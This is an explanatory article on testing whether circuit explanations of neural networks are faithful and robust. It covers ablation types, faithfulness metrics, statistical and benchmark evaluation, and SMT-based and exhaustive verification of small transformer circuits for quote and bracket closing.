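# Testing whether circuit explanations of neural networks are causal and robust

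## Circuits, ablation and what a proof about a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers have to infer it from the weights and from the values that pass through the network as it runs. They usually report a circuit, which is a small part of the network that they argue produces one particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. They often also describe the algorithm that the circuit carries out.

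Such an explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. The circuit may reproduce the behaviour on the examples researchers examined but not on others, or it may produce the behaviour in isolation while the full network produces it some other way. Most tests of circuits are experiments on a sample of inputs. More recently, a few researchers have turned to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, hoping to prove claims about a circuit for every input in a given set rather than only the inputs they tested.

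### Networks as graphs

Singling out part of a network requires a description of the whole network, usually a computation graph. Each node in the graph is an operation, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is an input to the second.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding. The embeddings are the initial values of the residual stream, a running total with one vector per token position. Every later component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it reads from, and the rest determine what it writes to the stream based on what it reads. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and apply a nonlinear function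 to each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer.

Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a head in layer 3 adds to it directly reaches every component in the later layers, and the graph has an edge from the head to each of them. Removing an edge is therefore more precise than removing a node, because only one later component loses the head's contribution. Investigators choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses attention heads and MLP layers, while other work uses single neurons.

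A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the output. The full model is the trained network with nothing removed or replaced.

### Ablation

A subgraph cannot run by itself, because its nodes still need inputs along the edges that the investigator has cut. Ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and a circuit's patching is the choice of values for everything outside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the result as f_C(x | C̄ = α), which is the output of circuit C on input x when the components outside it, C̄, have the fixed values α. Showing α explicitly is useful because the same subgraph with a different α is a different function.

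Zero ablation sets the missing outputs to 0. This is simple, but 0 is an arbitrary choice. The component may never output anything near 0, and later components may depend on its usual output as a constant offset. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the effect of the ablation depends on the choice of set. Resample ablation inserts the value the component takes on some other input. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the answer should be a later year. They run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, store the internal values, and feed those in along the cut edges, which preserves the sentence's form but removes the constraint that the year be later than 1973.

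*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average value, while resample ablation inserts values that really occur and then averages their effects. Faithfulness scores are sensitive to this choice, sometimes drastically, so the description of a circuit is incomplete without the ablation method used to test it.

### Three claims about one circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Its explanation is that 26 attention heads implement an algorithm that finds the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

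That explanation contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the circuit behaves like the full model. This is called faithfulness, and it always depends on a measure of agreement and a set of inputs. The second is that the circuit behaves like the stated algorithm. Testing this requires a reference program, which is a short symbolic version of the algorithm whose answers we can compare with the circuit's. The third is that the full model uses this circuit when it performs the task.

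A circuit cannot perfectly match both GPT-2 small and the algorithm, because the two disagree on some sentences. In 0.7% of the test sentences, the model gave the repeated name a higher score than the indirect object. A circuit that matched the model perfectly would copy those mistakes and so depart from the algorithm. Wang and colleagues also built sentences in which both names occur twice, by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day". The algorithm then has no name left to output, but the full model still produced an answer, which was the wrong name 23% of the time.

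It is harder to establish whether the model uses the circuit. In the 26-head circuit, the Name Mover Heads copy the surviving name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they disabled all of these heads at once, but the margin between the right and the wrong name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little or none of this work took over. A component can therefore be capable of a job that it does not do in the intact network, and running a subgraph in isolation shows only what it can do. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) makes the same point about circuits selected purely for their agreement with a reference program, which perform the task even though the unmodified model may perform it in another way. Evidence about use has to come from changing values inside the full model as it runs. Interchange interventions, for instance,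 copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Judging circuits on samples

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, all based on F(C), which is the circuit's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, averaged over the task's sentences. They used mean ablation, taking the means over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. For the full model, F was 3.56.

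The faithfulness measure is |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's average score and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's performance. Because this measure compares averages, a circuit that scores higher than the full model on half the sentences and lower on the rest could have a gap of zero.

The completeness criterion tests whether a circuit leaves out parts of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and combines their results with a logical OR, either one alone is faithful, but an explanation that names only one omits half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit C and the full model M to score similarly when the same components are removed from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets,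 so they tested only a sample. The differences were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built K one component at a time to maximize the difference, found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's entire score. How well the condition has been tested therefore depends on how thoroughly one searches for subsets that violate it.

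Minimality tests whether the circuit includes unnecessary components. For each component v, there should be some set K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K has been removed. Every component passed, but the threshold was low, requiring an effect of only 1% of the original score. A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Faithfulness alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the fuller circuit, but the completeness test showed what the cruder one lacked.

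Numbers like 87% have no obvious pass mark. Shi and colleagues tried to supply one with statistical hypothesis tests, which they applied to six circuits from the literature. Their equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model, whereas "equivalence" elsewhere in this field refers to a comparison with a reference program. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model on an input and vice versa, and the circuit passes if the data are compatible with roughly even odds. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remainder is still statistically related to that of the full model. Their minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes an edge of that path, and uses the resulting change to estimate the effect of removing a superfluous edge.

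Two of the six circuits came from transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, and these passed every test. None of the four circuits discovered in trained models passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for the later-year task failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges of the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those of the later-year circuit, without much effect on faithfulness. This is in tension with the minimality result of 2022, but the two studies used different criteria. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose a favourable K for each one, while Shi and colleagues tested edges and compared each with a random one.

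The discovered circuits were still much better than chance. Those for indirect objects and later years were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. However, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no difference, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* does not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that does much better than the full model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

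Current practice tends to score methods for finding circuits, and the standard yardstick is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025). It covers four kinds of task, from indirect objects to school science questions, and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its faithfulness measure is a ratio,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

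where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is a logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for a paired, altered input. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark then computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and high values reward circuits that perform the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best, and a circuit loses points for outperforming the full model as well as for falling short.

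On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75. The best method overall, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of ablating edges one by one, scored 0.03. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports entries that scored 0.02. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. On the difficult science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 in the original comparison was 0.18.

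These scores look close to perfect, but there are two reasons for caution. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, since including them early pulls f down. CMD is also barely affected by circuits with under 1% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read. CMD is an area, and these circuits take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so if all of them recovered nothing, it would rise by only about 0.01.

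### From an average to every input

If a circuit agrees with the full model on all 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. Testing more inputs lowers this bound but never brings it to zero, and the bound does not apply to inputs from other sources.

A single exception, however rare, refutes a claim about all inputs, so such a claim must be worded more exactly than a claim about an average. It needs a declared domain, which is the fixed set of inputs over which it is supposed to hold, and a definition of agreement that does not depend on tiny differences between logits. Somani defines agreement using the projected decision, which is the highest-scoring answer among a few candidate tokens. For closing a quotation, the candidates are the single and double quotation marks, and the rest of the vocabulary is ignored.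 Equivalence then means that the circuit's projected decision equals the reference program's answer for every input in the declared domain.

If the domain is finite and small, one can prove that a circuit matches a reference program by running both on every input and comparing the outputs. Somani's small quote-closing task has 128 inputs, so 128 matches are a proof and a single mismatch is a counterexample. Existence claims are even easier to prove. To show that cutting an edge can change the answer, one needs only a single input on which it does, called a witness.

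Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as domains grow. Somani's small model has a vocabulary of only 32 tokens, but that already allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of ten tokens. Where inputs or internal values vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does, even a tiny range contains infinitely many cases. Testing a grid of points does not solve this, because agreement at those points does not guarantee agreement between them. Hadad and colleagues start from the problem that a circuit may match its model at every sampled point but stop matching it after a very small change to the input.

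### Searching for a violation

The way around this is to treat the network as a set of equations and look for a solution that contradicts the claim. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows how to translate a network into such constraints. A weighted sum becomes an equation. The common activation function ReLU becomes a pair of conditions. If the input is positive, the output equals the input, and otherwise the output is 0. Each edge becomes an equation that connects one node's output to another's input.

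A network from that textbook is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). In this example, both inputs range over all numbers from 0 to 1, and cutting the edge from x₂ with zero ablation leaves the circuit ReLU(2x₁). To check the claim that the outputs of the circuit and the full model never differ by more than 1, the solver receives the equations for both, the limits on the inputs, and the negation of the claim, which is that the difference is greater than 1. Neither ReLU receives a negative input, so both return their inputs unchanged and the difference is x₂. The constraints therefore require x₂ to be both greater than 1 and at most 1. They are unsatisfiable, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the claim is instead that the outputs never differ by more than 0.5, the solver finds a solution, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ =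 1, which is a counterexample to the claim.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but the answer "no solution exists" depends on the solver being right. The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers account for this. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points, and when tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must produce an input that shows it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

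Computational difficulty is the main obstacle. With only linear equations and ReLU-like conditions, the problem is NP-complete. In practice, solvers handle many large cases but can take exponentially long on hard ones. Products of unknowns make the problem much harder, and exponentials make it undecidable in general. The attention heads of a standard transformer contain both, so solver-based work on transformers tends to use very small models or replace the difficult components with simpler ones.

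### Why a verifier may answer "unknown"

Many verifiers gain speed by approximating the set of possible outputs. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) sorts a verifier's possible answers into "holds", "violated" and "unknown". It calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds", and complete if the verifier never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Approximate verifiers are usually sound but incomplete.

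An example with a perfect circuit shows why. Suppose the full model and the circuit both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and the claim is that their outputs never differ by more than 0.5. The true difference is always 0. A verifier that bounds each output separately finds only that each lies between 0 and 1, which allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. It cannot prove the claim and has no counterexample, so it returns "unknown".

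The standard remedy is to divide the problem into pieces. For x between 0 and 0.5, both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, so they differ by at most 0.5. They also differ by at most 0.5 for x between 0.5 and 1, so one split proves the claim. Branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state of the art, repeats this step wherever the bounds are too loose. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and a verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown". That result means only that the proof attempt was inconclusive. When Somani retrained a small transformer and tried to prove its decisions stable under small internal disturbances, the verifier returned "unknown" at every size of disturbance, although no disturbance that changed a decision was ever found.

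Even without approximation, a "holds" result may not apply to the network as it runs. Solvers and verifiers reason about a network of exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in double precision, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They built networks that use such differences to behave one way in theory and another when deployed, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Deliberate sabotage is not the usual worry with a circuit explanation, but an ordinary network can also have two logits so close together that rounding decides between them. Enumeration has an advantage here because it tests the program that actually runs. Somani uses both methods, proving properties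 of an exact version of the circuit and running the ordinary floating-point version exhaustively to guard against errors in the translation.

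## Four properties checked on a small transformer's quote-closing circuit

The smallest network in Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* has about 8,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Somani trained it on two tasks, closing an open quotation with the matching single or double mark and closing an open bracket with a bracket of the right type. The declared domain for each task is a set of 128 prompts in a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Training stopped when the model chose the right candidate token every time on both tasks. Somani then extracted a separate circuit for each task.

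A network that can handle only 256 prompts has no practical use, but it is worth studying because one can state four precise properties of its circuits, determine whether each holds, and then see how much of an explanation they provide together.

Somani chose the architecture to suit a solver. A standard attention head turns its scores into weights with softmax, which uses exponentials. The small model instead uses sparsemax, which finds the set of weights nearest to the scores that are non-negative and sum to 1. If two positions score 0.6 and 0.2, sparsemax gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If they score 2 and 0.5, it gives them 1 and 0, whereas softmax would give the second position some weight however low its score. The MLPs use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

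Transformers also normalize the residual stream, which keeps its values from growing or shrinking too much between layers. The usual method, LayerNorm, divides by a standard deviation, which requires a square root. Somani's replacement, Signed L1 BandNorm, subtracts the mean from the vector's entries and then totals the positive and negative entries separately. It reduces any total above an upper limit to that limit, increases any total below a lower limit, and leaves totals between the two unchanged.

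Each of these replacements has a finite number of branches, like a program made of if-statements. In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani points out that once the branch is known, only affine arithmetic (multiplication by constants and addition) remains. Attention is still an exception, because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product can vary.

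### Equivalence, invariance and edge necessity

In the invented prompt *"cat sat*, two ordinary words follow a double quotation mark. The candidate tokens are the double and single quotation marks. If the circuit C gives the double mark a logit of 1.4 and the single mark 0.65, its projected decision, written d(C, x), is the double mark.

Equivalence is the claim that

for every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x),

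where D is the declared domain and P is the reference program. For this task P finds the opening mark and returns the same one, so circuit and program agree on *"cat sat*. They have to agree on the other 127 prompts as well. The size of the circuit's lead makes no difference, and logits of 1.4 and 1.39 would pass just as easily. Nor do the other 30 tokens in the vocabulary matter. If the circuit gave one of them a logit of 5, it would never close a quotation in ordinary use, but it would still be equivalent to P.

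Invariance needs a list of differences that ought not to matter. For closing quotations, these are differences in the words after the opening mark. Write x ~ x′ when two prompts differ only in such ways. The claim is then that

for every x and x′ in D with x ~ x′, d(C, x) = d(C, x′).

So *"cat sat* and *"dog ran* must get the same decision, whatever it is. The prompt *'cat sat* is in a different group because it opens with a single quote.

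Edge necessity has a different logical form:

for every edge e in C, there is an x in D with d(C∖e, x) ≠ d(C, x).

Here C∖e is the circuit without that edge, which Somani cuts by zero ablation. Suppose the edge carries an attention head's output to the logits, and information about the opening mark reaches them only through that head. Without the edge, the circuit must give the same answer to prompts that differ only in the opening mark. If that answer is the single mark, the decision on *"cat sat* has changed, so that prompt is a witness. If the answer is the double mark, the decision on *"cat sat* is unchanged, and the witness must be *'cat sat*.

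Because "for every" comes before "there is", each edge can have its own witness. This also makes the property easy to satisfy, since an edge that matters on one prompt in 128 counts as necessary, just like an edge that matters on all of them. Refuting the claim takes more work, because showing that an edge has no witness requires checking the whole domain.

### Robustness and the certified radius

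The remaining property concerns disturbances to the circuit's internal values, with the prompt left alone. Let r(x) be the final residual, which is the vector in the residual stream after the circuit's last component has written to it. Let G(r) be the projected decision that the rest of the computation produces from that vector. Robustness at size ε is the claim that

for every x in D, and every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, G(r(x) + δ) = G(r(x)).

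Nobody can list the possible values of δ, but in a model without a final normalization step one can find the worst of them by hand. Each token t has a row u_t in the unembedding matrix, which is the final matrix that turns the stream into logits, and the token's logit is the dot product u_t · r. (A constant added to each logit would change the margin below but not the rest of the argument.) Suppose the circuit prefers token a to token b. Write w for the difference between their rows, u_a − u_b. The margin, or a's lead over b, is

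m = w · r(x).

A disturbance δ changes the margin to m + w · δ, so the decision stands as long as w · δ is greater than −m. The most damaging δ moves every entry by the full ε in the harmful direction, down where w is positive and up where w is negative. Each entry then costs ε times the absolute value of the corresponding entry of w, and in total

w · δ = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = −ε‖w‖₁.

The sum of absolute values ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. No δ in the permitted range can lower the margin further, so the decision is safe whenever ε‖w‖₁ is less than m. The certified radius at x is therefore

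ρ(x) = m / ‖w‖₁.

This is an exact limit. At ε = ρ(x) the worst disturbance produces a tie, and anything larger can reverse the decision.

Some invented numbers for *"cat sat* show the calculation. Let the stream have four entries, with

r = (0.4, −0.2, 0.9, 0.1),
u for the double mark = (1, −0.5, 1, 0),
u for the single mark = (−0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5).

The dot products give the logits 1.4 and 0.65 from before, so the margin is 0.75. The difference between the rows is w = (1.5, −1, 0, −0.5), and its L1 norm is 3, so the certified radius is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. The worst disturbance at ε = 0.25 is (−0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25), which lowers the margin by 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.75, to zero. The third entry of the stream is the largest, but both rows weight it equally, so changing it doesn't affect the choice between the two marks.

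If there are more than two candidates, the radius at x is the smallest radius over all rivals. The radius for the whole domain is the smallest over all prompts, so a single prompt with a near-tie between candidates determines it.

A radius of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the stream's entries usually are. In the example, it is larger than two of the four entries. Suppose a second network wrote vectors twice as large to the stream and halved them whenever it read them. It would give the same logits on every prompt, but its certified radius would be 0.5. So radii from different models are not comparable without some correction for scale.

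### Why half the inputs came back "unknown"

Somani's circuits for the two tasks have 3 and 6 edges, and both passed all four checks. The properties also held when Somani replaced the attention heads with short programs. Within the declared domains, these four claims need no further testing.

However, the proof of robustness was fragile. On the retrained model, the verifier returned "unknown" for exactly 64 of the 128 prompts in each task, although Somani never found a changed decision.

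The normalization step, BandNorm, sits between the final residual and the unembedding matrix, so the simple formula for the radius no longer applies directly. Within one branch of BandNorm the calculation is still affine, and the same argument works with a different w. The verifier therefore first checks that no permitted disturbance moves the vector into another branch, then checks that no disturbance within the branch changes the decision. If the first check fails, it returns "unknown" without running the second.

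For example, suppose BandNorm's upper limit for the sum of the positive entries is 2, and on some prompt they add up to 1.99. A disturbance of 0.01 in each of several entries can push the total over the limit, where BandNorm uses another formula that the verifier's proof doesn't cover. The double mark might lead by a wide margin on both sides of the limit, but this verifier can't take that into account. A more elaborate verifier could prove the decision separately in each branch that the disturbance can reach.

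The pattern covers exactly half of each domain, which seems unlikely to be numerical bad luck. Somani suspects that whole classes of input lie close to a branch boundary, but notes that the pattern comes from one training run. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* had already said that any explanation that depends on a branch needs a margin at the branch's boundary, so that small changes do not switch the branch. A circuit can have a large margin between its two answers but almost none between two branches of its arithmetic.

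Removing normalization fixed the problem. Without BandNorm, there is no branch to leave at the last step, so the formula m / ‖w‖₁ applies unchanged and the verifier could prove the decisions directly. Because this is a different network, its proofs do not settle the 128 open cases in the earlier one, but they make it likely that the problem there was the proof method, not the decisions.

### What a solver adds to a list of 128 prompts

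Most of these checks don't need a solver. Equivalence takes one run per prompt, or 256 runs for the two circuits together. Invariance can reuse the decisions from those runs. Edge necessity takes at most one further run for each edge and prompt, which comes to 1,152 for nine edges. A laptop can do the total of about 1,400 runs very quickly, since the network has only 8,000 parameters. Somani acknowledges this for equivalence, describing it as a sanity check that exhaustive testing can handle.

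*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes that only solvers and related formal tools can make claims of impossibility precise. This is too strong for a domain that fits on a sheet of paper, where a complete list can also make such claims precise.

Listing cases fails for robustness because δ varies continuously. Even so, checking the model without normalization only requires evaluating the formula for ρ(x) 128 times. A solver or verifier becomes hard to avoid when branches lie between the disturbance and the decision, which is also where Somani's verifier got stuck.

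The remaining benefits are more modest. A solver can handle all four properties in one language. It can also work from a description of the domain, such as "any sequence with one opening mark", whereas enumeration has to generate the sequences one at a time. This makes no difference with 128 prompts, but it would matter a great deal with 10¹⁵ if the solver could handle the circuit. At this scale, Somani's experiment is best read as showing that one can translate an actual transformer circuit into a solver's language at all.

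### How the properties depend on each other

Passing four tests sounds like four pieces of evidence. For the quote circuit it is fewer, since equivalence already implies invariance. The reference program looks only at the opening mark, so it returns the same answer for any two prompts with x ~ x′. If the circuit matches the program everywhere, then

d(C, x) = P(x) = P(x′) = d(C, x′).

The argument works for any task in which the program ignores the differences that the investigator declared irrelevant. If the program responds to one of them, a circuit equivalent to the program must respond too, so invariance fails. The mistake is then in the specification, because the program contradicts the list of irrelevant differences.

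Invariance is more useful when equivalence is not yet established. If one could prove from the circuit's wiring that the words after the opening mark do not affect its decision, then testing one prompt with a double mark and one with a single mark would be enough to establish equivalence for all the others. An investigator can also test invariance without a reference program, for instance when a name clearly should not affect an answer but it is unclear how the model arrives at that answer.

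The reverse implication does not hold, because a circuit can have the other three properties and still be wrong on every prompt. Swapping the unembedding rows for the single and double marks in a circuit that passes all four checks flips every decision. The circuit then closes every quotation with the wrong mark and fails equivalence on all 128 prompts. It still treats *"cat sat* and *"dog ran* alike, and each edge still has its witness, because two decisions that differed before the swap also differ after it. The margins and the L1 norm stay the same, so the certified radii do not change.

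Equivalence guarantees that a circuit is robust at some ε, but not necessarily at a given ε. In a model without final normalization, a circuit that picks the right token without a tie has a positive margin, and therefore a positive radius, on each prompt. Because the domain has only 128 prompts, the smallest radius is also positive. Calling such a circuit "robust" therefore adds nothing unless the size of that radius is also reported.

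A large radius shows robustness only at the last step. The disturbance enters after every attention head and MLP in the circuit has finished, so the formula for ρ(x) contains only the final residual and two rows of the unembedding matrix. Two circuits that compute the same final residuals in different ways therefore have the same radii. Suppose an MLP early in the circuit multiplies one of its inputs by 100. A disturbance of 0.01 to that input would change the final residual by 1, four times the radius in the invented example. A margin at the end of the network doesn't support the explanation "this head finds the opening mark", since the head could be close to attending to the wrong token.

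*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this gap. It notes that researchers usually identify structures such as induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, by studying single inputs, and that scalable verifiers certify only outputs. Its method certifies that an attention mechanism persists throughout a bounded neighbourhood of an input. It covers only individual mechanisms and leaves circuits of several connected heads for later work.

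Edge necessity is the only one of the four properties that is tested by removing part of the mechanism and observing the effect. Equivalence cannot replace it, because a circuit with an extra edge that never affects the decision still matches the program on every prompt. Cutting that edge shows that it is unnecessary. Because the test cuts only one edge at a time, it does not rule out a smaller circuit that would also work. Stronger forms of minimality exist for that.

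Whether an edge counts as necessary also depends on the type of ablation. An edge that supplies only a constant offset can count as necessary under zero ablation, which Somani's definition uses, but not under mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, extracted circuits for similar tasks using mean ablation, with averages over the model's whole training distribution. Comparing the number of necessary edges in their circuits with the number in Somani's would require redoing one of the analyses.

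Edge necessity and robustness are connected for edges that lead straight to the output. Zero-ablating such an edge subtracts what the component wrote to the final residual. If the circuit is robust to disturbances of size ε, this subtraction can change a decision only if the component wrote more than ε to at least one entry. In a circuit with both properties, the component behind each final edge must therefore write more than ε to at least one entry on that edge's witnesses.

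### The full model is missing from all four

The definitions refer to the circuit, the reference program, the domain and the final residual, not to the full model. The full model's weights supply the circuit's components, but once Somani has extracted the circuit, every proof would still hold if the rest of the network were deleted.

Suppose the full model contains another head, left out of the circuit, that raises the logit of the single mark by 2 whenever the word "cat" appears. On *"cat sat*, the circuit gives the double mark a logit of 1.4 and the single mark 0.65, so it correctly predicts the double mark. The full model gives them 1.4 and 2.65, so it wrongly predicts the single mark. The circuit has all four properties, but it is a false account of what the model does with this prompt.

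Faithfulness therefore needs a check of its own. In terms of projected decisions, it is the claim that

for every x in D, d(M, x) = d(C, x),

where M is the full model, and testing it takes another 128 runs per task. Somani's small model is an easy case, because training continued until the model chose the right candidates. Wherever the model and the circuit are both right, they agree.

The certified radius can also connect the circuit's decision to the full model's. If the model has no final normalization, the full model and the circuit apply the same unembedding matrix to their own final residuals. If these two vectors differ by less than ρ(x) in every entry, the full model must make the same decision as the circuit, because the difference is within the disturbances the radius permits. In the invented example, everything outside the circuit could together change each entry of the residual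 stream by almost 0.25 without changing the answer. Unlike a check of robustness alone, this comparison requires running the full model and measuring its residual.

Two procedures that always choose the right one of two candidates will agree on every answer, even if they work in completely different ways. This agreement therefore doesn't show whether the full model uses the circuit's edges at all.

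### Checking a surrogate in place of the circuit

Most circuits come from models that were not designed for a solver. For these circuits, Somani proposes training a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to copy the circuit and then running the solver on the surrogate. The surrogate has none of the circuit's attention heads, and its equations are the kind that solvers handle best.

Somani applied the method to two behaviours of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. Their quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. Python code often opens a string directly after a parenthesis, and the model's vocabulary treats the parenthesis and the quotation mark as one token. One neuron activates on this token whether the mark is single or double. Another has a positive value for a double mark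 and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

The other circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and the average represents how deeply the lists are nested. A later head writes to the output only if the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

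The first step in checking such a circuit is to train the surrogate until it reproduces the circuit's answers. Somani's post *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) says that the surrogate matches the circuit exactly on every input in the bounded domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet. A search then goes through short programs built from a fixed set of templates, including counters, toggles, threshold detectors and small state machines. For each candidate program P, the solver looks for an input x on which

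P(x) ≠ d(S, x),

where S is the surrogate. If there is no such input, the program and the surrogate are equivalent on the domain.

For the quote task, the search produced a program that matched the circuit on all the examples used to select it. The solver then found a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quotation mark for this sequence, while the circuit and the surrogate both output a single quotation mark.

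The program's answer looks like the sensible one here, and the circuit gets the quotation wrong. The program still fails, because it was meant to describe the circuit. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the circuit's detector, which Gao and colleagues found, responds to a quotation mark joined to a parenthesis and may not respond to a bare mark between two exclamation marks. Somani reports that no other program in the template family matched the circuit on the whole domain either, though a longer program outside that family might.

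For the bracket task, the solver found no disagreement between the program and the surrogate, so the two are equivalent throughout the bounded domain. The surrogate matches the circuit there, so the program does too.

Both halves of that argument are necessary, but they are not equally secure. A refutation needs little trust in the surrogate, because Somani could check the counterexample on the circuit, but a proof depends on the surrogate entirely. If the surrogate had matched the circuit only on a sample, the proof would cover only the surrogate, and the circuit might still differ from the program on an untested input.

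Checking every input closes this gap but removes most of the reason for having a surrogate. Anyone who has run the circuit on the whole domain already has a table of its answers and can compare any program with that table directly. This is easy for ten-token sequences from an alphabet of three, which come to 59,049 inputs. The surrogate would be worth having on a domain too large to list, but there we can't check every input to confirm that it is a perfect copy.

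The bracket result also depends heavily on input length. Gao and colleagues predicted from their circuit that it would fail on long lists. Because the head takes an average, each additional token dilutes the signal from the open brackets, which eventually falls below the threshold. The researchers confirmed that even the unpruned model fails to close long nested lists correctly. A program that counts brackets and a circuit that averages them can give the same output on every ten-token sequence but different outputs on longer ones. The proof for short sequences is correct but doesn't reveal this failure, and the researchers found it by examining the mechanism.

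Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, avoid both the surrogate and the limit on length by extracting the program from the circuit's own weights. They trained small networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs, then calculated guaranteed bounds on each network's internal values under each possible logical condition. In one circuit that learned to tell whether a person has a father, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one, so its sign gives the answer. The circuit therefore computes exactly "there is someone who is this person's father", in family trees of any size. A separate check compares the extracted formula with the intended one.

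This works because Hara and Watanabe restricted the networks severely. Each has at most 12 hidden nodes, its states between steps can only be +1 or −1, and its counts stop at 8. Of 140 training runs, 96 ended in a proof. When the task was to decide whether a point in a graph has two outgoing edges, all ten circuits made no errors on validation and test data, but Hara and Watanabe could prove only eight correct, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. For the relation "is a sister of", six of the ten circuits made no errors on those data, and they could prove only one of the six correct.

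## A verified quote-closing circuit inside a GPT-2-sized model

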